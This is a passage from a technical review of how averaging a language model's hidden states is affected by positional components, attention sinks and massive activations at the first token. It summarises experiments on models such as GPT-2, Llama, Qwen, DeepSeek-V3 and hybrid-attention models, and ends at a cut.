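| $\text{pos}_t$ | +3 | −1 | −2 | | |

The value 6 for text A at position 2 breaks down into 5 − 1 + 1 + 1, where the last 1 is the residual. At position 1, both texts have a residual of zero, so the three means fully account for their values.

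The positional components sum to zero because each is a difference from the overall mean. The ordinary mean of a whole text is therefore $\mu + \text{ctx}_c$, and any positional effect left in it is the same for all texts. Leaving out position 1 lowers the average by 1.5 for both texts, so it does not change the difference between them.

Song and Zhong applied the method to four models, using 512-token texts and omitting the first token because it receives so much attention. They measured the size of the positional component by dividing the largest singular value of the positional vectors by that of all the hidden states after subtracting $\mu$. The largest singular value describes how strongly a set of vectors varies along its main direction, so a ratio near 1 means that the strongest pattern in the hidden states is positional. The table gives averages over layers for two collections of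 text.

| Model | Positional encoding | OpenWebText | WikiText |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Added vector | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| BERT | Added vector | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 | Rotary | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The positional component is much larger in GPT-2 and BERT, which add a position vector, than in the other two models. Results from GPT-2 and BERT are therefore a poor guide to how much position affects averages in current models. The four models also differ in size, training data and, in BERT's case, the attention mask, so the position encoding may not explain the whole gap.

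The ratio also varies with layer depth. In GPT-2 on OpenWebText, it stayed above 0.97 up to layer 8, then fell to 0.63 at layer 10 and 0.08 at the last layer. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position by then, because the final hidden states feed straight into the prediction. In BLOOM, the ratio rose with depth, from 0.01 at the embeddings to 0.59 at the deepest layer listed. In Llama 2, it stayed between 0.146 and 0.154 through most of the network, and the positional vectors varied almost entirely along one direction. A few extremely large values may dominate the Llama 2 calculation, even with the first token removed.

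In GPT-2 and BERT, the positional vectors were nearly orthogonal to the context vectors, with cosine similarities of about 0.05 or less. The context vectors clustered by document and topic, so subtracting the positional vectors in these models removes little topic information. The separation was weaker in Llama 2, where cosine similarities ranged from 0.19 to 0.32 depending on the text, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors according to Song and Zhong.

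### Where along a text the positional component changes

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, used the same kind of averaging to follow the positional component from layer to layer. They trained versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama with different positional encodings and averaged hidden states over 32,000 texts. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had distinct positional vectors, and those of all later tokens were nearly alike. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed along the whole text. The first-layer pattern also appeared in Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B.

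Uneven attention explains why the first few positions change fastest. If a first-layer head spread its attention evenly, its average output over many texts would be the same at every position, because averaging over more words doesn't change the expected result. Real heads attend more to some words than to others. This has no effect at the first token, which can attend only to itself, and has more effect as the number of available words grows.

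A small example gives the size of the effect. Suppose half of all words add +1 to some coordinate and the other half −1, in random order, and a head gives the +1 words three times the weight of the −1 words. The first token's output averages 0 over many texts. For the second token, two +1 words give 1, one word of each kind gives (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and two −1 words give −1. One word of each kind is twice as likely as either of the other cases, so the average is 0.25. Continuing in the same way gives these averages:

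| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Far into the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average output | 0 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Half of the total change occurs between the first and second tokens. In a simulation with 10,000 random sequences, Dong and colleagues also found a fast rise over the first positions followed by a plateau.

The early tokens then seem to pass positional information to later tokens. In a model without positional encoding where each token could attend only to the previous 512, the number of distinct positional vectors grew by 512 with every layer, as if the information spread forwards one window at a time. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues deleted the positional component of the first four tokens inside the attention step of the rotary model. The positional vectors beyond position 256 then had a cosine similarity of 0.17 to their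 original values. Deleting the component from tokens 4 to 256 instead left the similarity at 0.99.

That deletion also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.06 to over 1,000. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first few tokens serve as anchors for all later positions. But when they deleted everything that attention reads out from those four tokens, instead of only the positional component, perplexity rose only to 11.98, so losing the positional information cannot by itself explain the much larger increase. Much of the damage probably came from the unnatural vector that the partial deletion left behind, which later tokens still attended to heavily.

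After the opening tokens, the positional component keeps changing, but slowly. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) averaged hidden states over 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens and looked for single coordinates that rose or fell steadily along the text. They found such coordinates in most layers of the decoders they examined, including decoders without position embeddings. They discarded the first 30 tokens, whose values are often huge, so their result applies only to the rest of the text. An average that leaves out the opening tokens therefore still includes hidden states that drift with position.

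Yu and colleagues also found evidence that the causal mask produces much of this signal. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In layers 2 to 8, they prevented the tokens of the requested pair from attending to anything before them, as if the pair came first in the list. Attention to the pair then increased in layers 15 to 20, where the mask was unchanged, and the model retrieved the value more often. Giving the pair the position numbers of the first pair did not have this effect, and reduced attention to the pair when it was near the end of the list. The position number apparently matters less than how much text a token can attend to.

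This makes the positional view hard to separate from the missing-context view. In a decoder, a hidden state with few tokens before it carries less meaning and is also marked as early, and the intervention by Yu and colleagues changed both at once. But the missing-context view predicts the largest effect when the important words come late, whereas a positional component is the same whatever the text is about.

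### Reading position with a probe

A probe trained to predict a token's position from its hidden state tests for positional information without averaging over texts. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained six-layer encoders with different position encodings. Encoders have no causal mask, so any information about absolute position in their hidden states has to come from the position encoding or the text itself. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of variance in position that a linear probe can predict, on texts of 512 tokens.

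| Encoding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Learned score for each distance | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Rotary | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

With rotary encoding and no mask, the probe could recover little about absolute position at any layer. This supports the idea that the mask is an important source of positional information in rotary decoders. The model with added vectors lost most of its positional information in the last layer, as GPT-2 did. The paper's text gives the last-layer figure as 0.34 instead of 0.24, but the drop is large either way. Lequeu and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the training task of predicting hidden words. When they trained a model that kept position in separate coordinates, it lost positional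 information only if the prediction step used those coordinates.

They also trained probes to predict how far a token was through its own sentence. The probe on the rotary model reached 0.73. In the model with separate coordinates, all of this information was in the coordinates for meaning. Words and grammar are often enough to show whether a sentence is beginning or ending, so a successful position probe does not prove that a hidden state has a positional component separate from its content.

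Decoders hold more information about order. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) gave 665-million-parameter decoders lists of 20 objects in boxes and trained probes to predict an item's place in the list. When the decoder used rotary encoding in every layer, the probes were right 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. Accuracy fell to 82.7 percent when the decoder used rotary encoding only in layers with a short attention window and no positional encoding in the others. Probes trained to predict which object belonged to the item were about 99 percent accurate in both models.

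An item's place in a list differs from its token position, although the two rise together when all items have about the same length. Enouen and Galhotra note that several recent models, including Llama 4 and SmolLM3, vary their positional encoding between layers. Positional signals in these models may therefore differ in strength from those in older rotary models.

### What an average at one position includes

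The averaging method cannot separate any effect of being first from the effect of whatever texts tend to begin with, because the mean over texts at position 1 includes both. In the worked example, $\text{pos}_1$ is +3. If both texts open with "The", and that word adds 3 to the coordinate wherever it appears, the method still attributes the whole +3 to position. The problem is greatest near the start, because openings are more conventional than middles. News reports often begin with a place name, and stories often begin with a character or a setting.

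Tests on random tokens, which have no conventional openings, show that position has an effect of its own. Song and Zhong found that BLOOM's positional vectors kept a similar smooth, low-dimensional shape on sequences of random tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, Ruscio and colleagues measured average leakage of 0.012 on natural text and between 0.011 and 0.013 on random tokens. These tests do not show how much of $\text{pos}_t$ on natural text comes from position and how much from habits of writing. Starting each text at a random point in a longer document would help separate the two, because position 1 would no longer coincide with the document's opening.

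Dong and colleagues call what remains after subtracting the positional vector the "semantic vector", but the subtraction removes only what all the texts have in common at a position. Song and Zhong found that their residual contained information about the individual token. A residual can also contain positional effects that vary with the text, as when an attention head treats early names differently from early verbs. Subtracting $\text{pos}_t$ from an early token's hidden state would leave both in place, and it would not add the context that the token lacks.

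## The first token as an outlier

Much of the trouble with early tokens may come from the first token and a few others that resemble it. In many current models, a few coordinates of the first token's hidden state are hundreds or thousands of times larger than those of other tokens. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first token and 1 at the other 99 tokens of a text, its average is about 11, and the first token accounts for 10 of that. These large values, called massive activations, are also nearly the same in every text, so they carry almost no information about what a particular text means.

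The first token also tends to receive a disproportionate share of attention. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount how Xiao and colleagues (2023) found this while looking for an efficient way to run models on long streams of text. When Xiao and colleagues kept only the most recent tokens in the model's memory, perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping four initial tokens fixed this, although those tokens carry almost no meaning. Xiao and colleagues named the pattern the attention sink. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) then linked attention sinks to massive activations, which they found almost exclusively at first tokens and at delimiters such as periods. They compared massive activations to bias terms, which are constants that a network adds regardless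 of its input.

### How a massive activation forms

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, traces the process in Llama 2 7B. It begins in the attention step, where the first token attends only to itself, which amounts to multiplying its vector by the same matrix in every text. In the early layers, this turns the vector towards one direction. Later tokens also mix in the vectors of other tokens, and their own vectors seldom point in that direction.

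A feed-forward network in an early layer then amplifies whatever lies along this direction. The network multiplies two linear functions of its input, and in this layer both functions respond to nearly the same direction, so the multiplication works almost like squaring. For coordinate $k$ of the output,

$$\text{FFN}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top \tilde h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta,$$

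where $\tilde h$ is the hidden state after rescaling to length $\sqrt{d}$, $d$ is the number of coordinates, $s$ is a vector of length one along the trigger direction, and $\theta$ is the angle between $\tilde h$ and $s$. Because of the square, a token with a cosine of 0.5 to the trigger direction gets 625 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.02. The factor $\lambda_k$ is very large for only a few coordinates, which is why only those coordinates grow. They share the same trigger direction, so they grow together and in nearly fixed proportions.

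The large values then stay in the residual stream. Later layers typically add values two or three orders of magnitude smaller to these coordinates, until a layer near the end cancels the large values by adding almost their exact opposite. In Llama 2 7B, the large values appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear in the 31st. In Qwen3 8B, they appear in the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two. An average taken at any middle layer of these models therefore includes them.

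Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found that massive activations appear abruptly in one early layer, which was layer 2 in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini, layer 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B. They attribute the growth to the feed-forward network and the normalization step just before it. The normalization step already enlarges the first token more than the others. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations returned in the last two layers, so reading from the end of a network doesn't reliably avoid them.

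Whether the first token produces massive activations hardly depends on which token it is. Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary token in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4 and 99.9 percent produced massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from languages with little training data. The same tokens rarely produced massive activations at later positions.

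A BOS token's hidden state is the same for every input, so Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, is a better test of whether the first token's hidden state depends on the input. Shi and colleagues gave it arithmetic problems, general-knowledge questions and other inputs, ranging from about ten tokens to over a thousand. From layer 7 on, the first token's hidden state had nearly the same length and direction for all of them.

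### Why attention settles on the first token

Before each attention step, most current models rescale every hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose the first token's hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1 or −1. Rescaling turns the 1,000 into about 64 and the others into about 0.06, whereas an ordinary token whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 stays the same. The small coordinates that distinguish one first word from another therefore shrink by a factor of about 16, and the attention step receives nearly the same vector whatever the first word is. Averages are usually taken over the hidden states before rescaling, so they include the full 1,000.

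Each attention head computes a nearly constant key from this nearly constant vector. Sun and colleagues found that, within a head, the keys of tokens with massive activations vary along only one or two dimensions. In some heads, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys, so almost every later token gives the first token a high attention score. No sink forms in heads where the queries lie closer to ordinary keys. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B, the first token's vector becomes much longer at the same layer where the sink appears.

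Softmax makes the attention weights in a head add up to one, so the head must attend to something even when no earlier token is useful for the next prediction. If it puts most of the weight on such a token, whose vector is constant, it adds nearly the same thing to every token, which has little effect. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes this as a fixed bias and lists other theories. According to one, the first token limits how much information the other tokens exchange, which keeps their hidden states from becoming too alike in deep networks.

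Two training experiments support the idea that sinks help heads ignore text. In the first, Rizwan and colleagues trained small models to retrieve a value from a text. When they trained the models only on the final answer, the first token received 4.9 percent of the attention. When they also trained them to predict the next token at every position, it received 31.6 percent, and retrieval was about equally accurate. The models had only about a million parameters, and the larger figure varied from 8.9 to 45.5 percent between runs. The difference is still in the expected direction, because a model that predicts at every position more often has to predict where the earlier text helps little.

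In the second experiment, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and measured the share of heads with a sink, meaning that some token in the first half of a text received more than 30 percent of the head's attention on average. In the standard model, 46.0 percent of heads had a sink. The share fell to 13.0 percent in a model trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, and to 1.2 percent with at least 2,048 tokens. They conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words and ignore distant ones. But they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, and the two restricted models were never trained to predict tokens with so little context, so the drop may partly be an effect of the test.

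### Whether massive activations cause attention sinks

Shi and colleagues argue that the first token's hidden state becomes huge and nearly constant in a single layer, its keys become nearly identical across inputs, and attention then concentrates on it, forming an attention sink. They attribute the sink to these changes rather than to softmax. They weakened it in Qwen3-4B by setting the first token's coordinates that normalization amplifies most to zero before each attention step.

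Sun and colleagues describe much the same sequence in existing models, but deny that sinks need massive activations. They changed the normalization in their 7-billion-parameter model and trained it again each time:

| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before each step (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
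| After each step, and before it only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replaced by a function applied to each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

In the last two models, the massive activations almost disappeared, while sinks stayed about as common or became more common. This is good evidence that a sink can form without a massive activation. The evidence that massive activations can exist without sinks is weaker, because it comes mainly from the models trained only on long contexts. In those models, the largest activation rose above 7,000, and in one case above 42,000, while the share of heads with a sink fell.

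Attention sinks don't require abrupt growth in one layer either. Sun and colleagues trained a model with attention layers in place of all the feed-forward networks. Its large values grew gradually over several layers and reached only 637, yet 73.9 percent of its heads had a sink.

One of Shi and colleagues' observations also fits their account poorly. In Qwen3-4B, a sink already appears in layer 7, the same layer where the massive activation first appears. Attention comes before the feed-forward network within a layer, so that layer's feed-forward output can't have caused the sink. Shi and colleagues suggest that the first token's direction had already become constant by then. If so, the constant direction matters more than the size of the values, which would also explain why sinks remained when Sun and colleagues removed the large values. Their comparison measured the size of the activations,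 not how similar the first token's hidden states were across texts, so it doesn't rule this out.

GPT-2 gives a further reason to doubt that attention sinks have a single cause. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the model's sink to a learned bias in the queries, the way the first feed-forward network transforms the position vector, and the structure of the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other models have sinks without all of these components, so the paper concludes that the mechanism must differ between architectures.

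The two groups also disagree about whether models need sinks. Shi and colleagues found that setting 10 percent of the first token's coordinates to zero raised Qwen3-4B's average on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91, but setting all of them to zero lowered it to 37.89. They infer that sinks carry useful signals. However, zeroing every coordinate removes the whole hidden state from attention, not just the sink. Sun and colleagues trained models from scratch with almost no sinks and found that perplexity was no worse. Models trained with sinks probably come to depend on them, though models can also be trained to work without them.

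Given this dispute, someone averaging hidden states can't conclude from heavy attention to the first token that its hidden state is an outlier. The hidden state's norm is a better test and is easy to measure.

### Other tokens with massive activations

Periods and newlines can become outliers in a similar way. Sun and colleagues found that the embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the learned weights of the normalization step, which makes the embeddings unusually long after normalization. Many early attention heads then make such a token attend mostly to itself, whatever comes before it. This puts it in nearly the same situation as the first token, and the feed-forward network amplifies it in the same way. In Llama 2 7B, the hidden states of different tokens with massive activations had cosine similarities close to 1 after this amplification.

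In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed all eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through several models. The large values were concentrated at "Summer" and the first period, and tokens that were not sinks had no pronounced peaks. Across other inputs, they also found sinks at commas, newlines and common words such as "the", "is", "of" and "in", but the first token was the most frequent sink. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) also reports that punctuation can become a local sink, but describes the first token as a more reliable sink because it has little meaning of its own under the causal mask.

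Leaving out position 1 therefore doesn't remove every outlier. In a text whose first sentence has 20 words, the first period may be an outlier at around position 21, well after tokens whose hidden states have normal norms. Filtering hidden states by norm would remove it, but a position cutoff would do so only by chance.

### Models with gated attention

If sinks exist because a head cannot attend to nothing, a way to switch off a head's output should make them unnecessary. Gated attention provides one by multiplying each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token's hidden state. Qiu and colleagues (2025), as reported by Rizwan and colleagues, tested this in a model with 15 billion parameters. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from about 1,053 to about 94. When all heads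 shared one gate, the activations shrank but the first token still received 30.1 percent of the attention.

The experiments by Sun and colleagues gave consistent results and also showed what kind of gate is necessary. The last two columns below use the same scale as in the normalization experiment, so the 46.0 percent is a share of heads, not of attention.

| Gate | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
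| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per head, depends on the hidden state | 6.4% | 186 |
| One per coordinate, depends on the hidden state | 4.5% | 202 |
| One for all heads, depends on the hidden state | 31.2% | 316 |
| Depends only on position | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Depends only on the token embedding | 31.1% | 1,966 |

A gate works best when it responds to context and controls each head separately. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the sink acts as a makeshift gate.

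Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in their small models. The gate lowered the first token's share of attention from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, a drop far smaller than the variation between runs. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the model of Qiu and colleagues, so the gates had not learned to close during 1,500 training steps. This result is weak evidence about large models, but it shows that adding a gate to the architecture does not guarantee a normal first token.

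Another approach adds a learned sink parameter, which takes a share of the attention without belonging to any token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that this doesn't fully work in DeepSeek-V4, where the first token can still receive substantial attention.

### Models with hybrid attention

Several recent models use full attention in only some of their layers. The other layers use linear attention or a related method, which keeps a fixed-size running summary and updates it with each token, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. Su and colleagues examined massive activations in 12 public models of this kind, with 1.2 billion to 397 billion parameters.

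In these hybrids, the large values tend to rise just before each full-attention layer and fall after it. They form separate peaks when full-attention layers are far apart, but stay high between layers that are close together, approaching the long plateau of an ordinary transformer. Su and colleagues also trained hybrids with a single full-attention layer at different depths, and the peak moved with the layer.

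The table covers half of the models. It compares the token that received the most attention, usually the first, with tokens near positions 8 and 64 that were not among the top three sinks. The value for each token is its largest coordinate, averaged over the layers between full-attention layers.

| Model | Sink token | Token near position 8 | Token near position 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi Linear 48B Base | 37.6 | 22.1 | 18.7 |
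| Qwen3.5-35B Base | 19.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 244.6 | 20.8 | 16.7 |
| Nemotron-H-56B | 342.8 | 130.6 | 96.3 |
| Zamba2-2.7B | 308.4 | 73.9 | 70.7 |

The sink token's largest coordinate is 2 to 15 times that of the token near position 64, a much smaller gap than the factor of hundreds or thousands in ordinary transformers. The largest coordinate of the token near position 8 is at most about a third larger than that of the token near position 64, and in one Qwen3.5 model it is slightly smaller. This supports the claim that the outlier is a particular token rather than the opening of the text in general, though the comparison excluded strong sinks near position 8 by design.

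The choice of layer matters more in hybrid models because the sink token's largest coordinate tends to peak just before a full-attention layer. In Kimi Linear, its value there was on average about 3 times its highest value in the preceding run of other layers, and in Nemotron-H-8B it was about 6 times. The peaks also appear in the Qwen3.5 models, even though their full-attention layers have gates. In smaller models that Su and colleagues trained, adding such gates greatly reduced the peak but did not eliminate it.

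Hybrid models depend on these values. In six hybrids with up to 1.3 billion parameters, Su and colleagues set the four largest coordinates of the first token to zero before every full-attention layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. Accuracy on one retrieval task, which requires finding a long identifier in irrelevant text, fell from 36.9 to 4.3 percent. Zeroing four random coordinates made little difference in the two models where they tried it. By contrast, leaving the first token out of an average doesn't change the other tokens' hidden states, because the model has already computed them.

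### Which models need the first token left out

Averages of middle-layer hidden states should leave out the first token in decoders that use full attention in every layer and normalize only before each attention and feed-forward block, such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-7B. The case for leaving it out is clearest in these models. Doing so loses little information because the first token's hidden state depends only on that token.

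Models with gated or hybrid attention need to be checked at the layer being used. The outlier is usually smaller in these models, but a coordinate 10 times its normal size can still affect the average over a short text, and leaving out one token still loses little information. The same check can find periods and other delimiters with massive activations anywhere in the text.

The first token being an outlier is not a reason to leave out the second token or the tenth. In a model with a BOS token, the first word of the text is at position 2, where massive activations are rare. If ordinary early tokens distort an average, it must be because they lack context or because of the smaller positional component in hidden states after the first token.

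Skipping many tokens at the start of a text can also make early tokens look worse than they are. If an average leaves out the first 50 tokens of a story, it leaves out the first token and usually the first period, so any improvement might come from removing those two alone. Comparing this average with one that leaves out only the hidden states with unusually large norms would show whether removing the other 48 tokens makes a difference.

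## The view that meaning is spread across tokens

People who average all the tokens of a text assume that no single hidden state holds its whole meaning. The best argument for averaging simplifies Song and Zhong's decomposition of the hidden state at position $t$ to three parts:

$$h_t = m + p_t + e_t.$$

Here $m$ is the part shared by all tokens in the text, $p_t$ depends only on position, and $e_t$ is specific to the token and reflects, for example, the identity of the word. The mean over all tokens keeps $m$, and its positional part again cancels when one compares texts of equal length. If the token-specific parts are uncorrelated, their average over 100 tokens is typically a tenth as large as the part at a single token. Those of neighbouring tokens are probably correlated, so averaging shrinks them less. With an average correlation of 0.1 between tokens, the average would be about a third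 as large as the part at a single token.

Early tokens may hold less of $m$ than later ones. Suppose $n$ tokens each hold all of $m$ and one more holds only a fraction $a$, while the token-specific parts are equally large and unrelated. If a single full token has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 (squared signal divided by noise variance), the average of the $n$ tokens has a ratio of $n$. Adding the weaker token changes this to $(n+a)^2/(n+1)$, which is higher whenever $a$ is at least one half. Adding ten tokens that hold none of $m$ to 90 full ones lowers the ratio only from 90 to 81. On these assumptions, a few weak early tokens do little harm to the average of a long text, as long as their vectors are of ordinary length.

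### Translated sentences in DeepSeek-V3

A sentence and its translation share a meaning but few words, so whatever their hidden states have in common should be mostly meaning. Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) used this in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* to find out how many tokens hold the shared meaning. They gave DeepSeek-V3 about 5,000 English sentences from books and, separately, their published Spanish translations. Each sentence had 40 to 80 tokens, and they dropped the last two tokens because these were consistently punctuation.

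They compared the two languages with a measure called Information Imbalance. For each sentence, one finds its nearest neighbour among the English vectors, then checks how far down the list of Spanish neighbours the same sentence appears. If $r^B$ is its rank in the second space, with 0 for the nearest, then for $N$ sentences

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N-1}\,\big\langle r^B \;\big|\; r^A = 0 \big\rangle,$$

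where the angle brackets stand for the average over all sentences. The value is 0 if the nearest neighbours always agree and about 1 if the English vectors are no help in predicting the Spanish ones. With 2,001 sentences, a value of 0.2 means that the nearest English neighbour is on average 200 places down the Spanish list, compared with about 1,000 by chance.

The measure can differ depending on which set of vectors the comparison starts from. Suppose one set encodes both topic and tone and another encodes only topic. Neighbours in the first set will also be close in the second, but neighbours in the second may differ in tone and so be far apart in the first.

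Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the hidden states of the last 20 tokens and found an Information Imbalance of about 0.2 in layers roughly 40 to 90 percent of the way through DeepSeek-V3. The lowest value in any layer of Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.3. When they shuffled the Spanish sentences so that the pairs no longer matched, the value was close to 1 at every layer.

They then varied how many tokens they used, counting back from the end of each sentence. Using more tokens made the two languages' representations much better at predicting each other, so the last token alone did not hold all the shared meaning. In sentences of 100 to 200 tokens, the Information Imbalance fell to about 0.05 at around 50 tokens and stayed there. In the shorter sentences, it was lowest at around 20 tokens and then rose as they added more.

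Acevedo and colleagues suggest that the last tokens added in the shorter sentences were close to the start and so had little information about the whole sentence. This is one of the few results that count against including early tokens, but the evidence is indirect. Joined vectors need the same number of tokens for every sentence, so the window presumably stopped at 38, the usable length of the shortest sentences. In an 80-token sentence, that window would leave out the first 40 tokens. The rise might also come from word order, because words far from the end of a sentence may line up poorly with those in its translation. However, the longer sentences should have had the same problem and showed no rise, which makes the early-token explanation more plausible.

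Acevedo and colleagues compared joining and averaging using only the last 20 tokens. Averaging lowered the Information Imbalance at every layer, most in the first and last layers. They attribute this to averaging removing positional information. In the first layers, averaging may also make it easier to match sentences by names and other words that both versions contain, so the improvement may not come entirely from meaning.

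A separate comparison of English with Italian measured what share of a sentence's nearest neighbours were the same in both languages. At the best layer, the overlap was roughly 0.1 for the last token, 0.2 for the last 20 tokens concatenated and 0.4 for their average. Averaging the last 20 tokens therefore worked much better than using only the last one, but it left out at least the first 18 tokens of every sentence, so the result doesn't show whether an average should include the opening.

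Acevedo and colleagues also measured how well tokens in the same sentence predict each other. In the first layer, the last token predicted only tokens close to it. In a middle layer, it also predicted tokens much further back, as expected if all the tokens shared a part like $m$.

For English, Spanish and Italian, an earlier token predicted the last token better than the reverse in the middle layers. If the last token contained everything that earlier tokens did and more, it should have been the better predictor. For German and Hungarian, the difference reversed in the later layers, which Acevedo and colleagues connect to DeepSeek-V3's weaker representations of these languages.

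### Generated tokens and the images they describe

Wang and colleagues have the strongest experimental evidence for averaging, though it concerns tokens the model generates rather than text it reads. They gave Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images, without the images, each after the words "Imagine what it would look like to see". They then compared the final-layer hidden states of the first 128 tokens of each answer with vectors that DINOv2, a vision model, produced from the actual images.

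Kernel alignment makes this comparison possible even though the two models' vectors have different dimensions. For $n$ captions with vectors $u_i$ and images with vectors $v_i$, one first computes two tables of similarities:

$$K_{ij} = u_i^\top u_j, \qquad L_{ij} = v_i^\top v_j.$$

If captions 3 and 8 describe similar-looking buildings, $L_{38}$ should be high, and $K_{38}$ should also be high if the language model represents how the buildings look. After setting the diagonals to zero and adjusting the other entries so that every row and column sums to zero, one computes

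$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\langle \tilde K, \tilde L\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle \tilde K, \tilde K\rangle\,\langle \tilde L, \tilde L\rangle}},$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. CKA stands for centered kernel alignment. It works like a correlation coefficient: 1 means that the two tables match apart from scale, and about 0 means that they are unrelated. This is the debiased version. The ordinary version can give high values to unrelated vectors when they have many coordinates and there are few examples.

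The table gives the alignment for different ways of pooling the generated tokens. The last column is a second measure, the share of each example's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models.

| Pooling of generated tokens | CKA | Shared neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of all 128 | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| Largest value in each coordinate | 0.351 | 0.124 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.293 | 0.098 |
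| Best single token | 0.291 | 0.091 |

The mean did better than any individual token, including the last. Alignment also rose as Wang and colleagues averaged over more of the answer, and the same pattern appeared in other models and in answers of up to 512 tokens. When they divided each answer into thirds, mixtures of the three averages did better than any one of them. This also held for mathematics problems, science questions and descriptions of proteins.

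The comparison is somewhat unfair to single tokens, though. The "best single token" is the position that works best across all 1,024 answers, but that position holds different words in different answers. Position 40 might come just after the building's name in one answer and partway through a restatement of the question in another. A rule that chose a token by its content could do better than any fixed position.

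### What the position of a generated token means

Alignment rose over the course of the answers as the text became more specific. Qwen3-14B typically began with a generic opening such as "Okay, the user wants", repeated the request, gave background on the subject and then described the scene.

The words don't have to be specific, however. Wang and colleagues turned off the model's thinking mode, which normally produces this preamble, and put the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of the answer. Alignment rose sharply during the phrase, before the model had written anything about the scene. This was possible because every generated token can attend to the whole caption. Even the first token of an answer comes after all the relevant content, so these results don't test the early tokens that the missing-context view is about.

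The prompt tokens are closer to that case, and averaging them did not help. Their mean had an alignment of 0.184, compared with 0.410 for generated tokens. It was no better than the best individual tokens near the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to missing context, as does the work on echo embeddings. Each prompt also starts with the same instruction, whose hidden states are identical for every caption.

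The gap between 0.184 and 0.410 probably overstates the advantage of generated tokens, because both figures come from the final layer. Wang and colleagues found that prompt tokens align best in the middle layers, while generated tokens align best in late ones. Comparing each method at its best layer would be fairer.

They also tested how well the vectors predict which images look alike. The first two columns of numbers below concern the ten images most similar to each image. The last column measures how well groups of similar captions match groups of similar images, where 0 is chance and 1 means the groups are identical.

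| Vector | Share of the ten found | Median rank of the first one found | Agreement between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generated tokens, mean | 0.121 | 7 | 0.095 |
| Caption, mean | 0.078 | 12 | 0.040 |
| Caption, last token | 0.062 | 19 | 0.045 |
| Generated tokens, last token | 0.029 | 39 | 0.006 |

Here, averaging the caption's tokens beat using only its last token on two of the three measures, so averaging can help even when the model reads text without generating any. The last generated token did worst, perhaps partly because the answers stop at 128 tokens, often mid-sentence. The sample answer about a Dublin power station ends with "Now", the first word of a new paragraph.

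### Whether averaging combines information or removes noise

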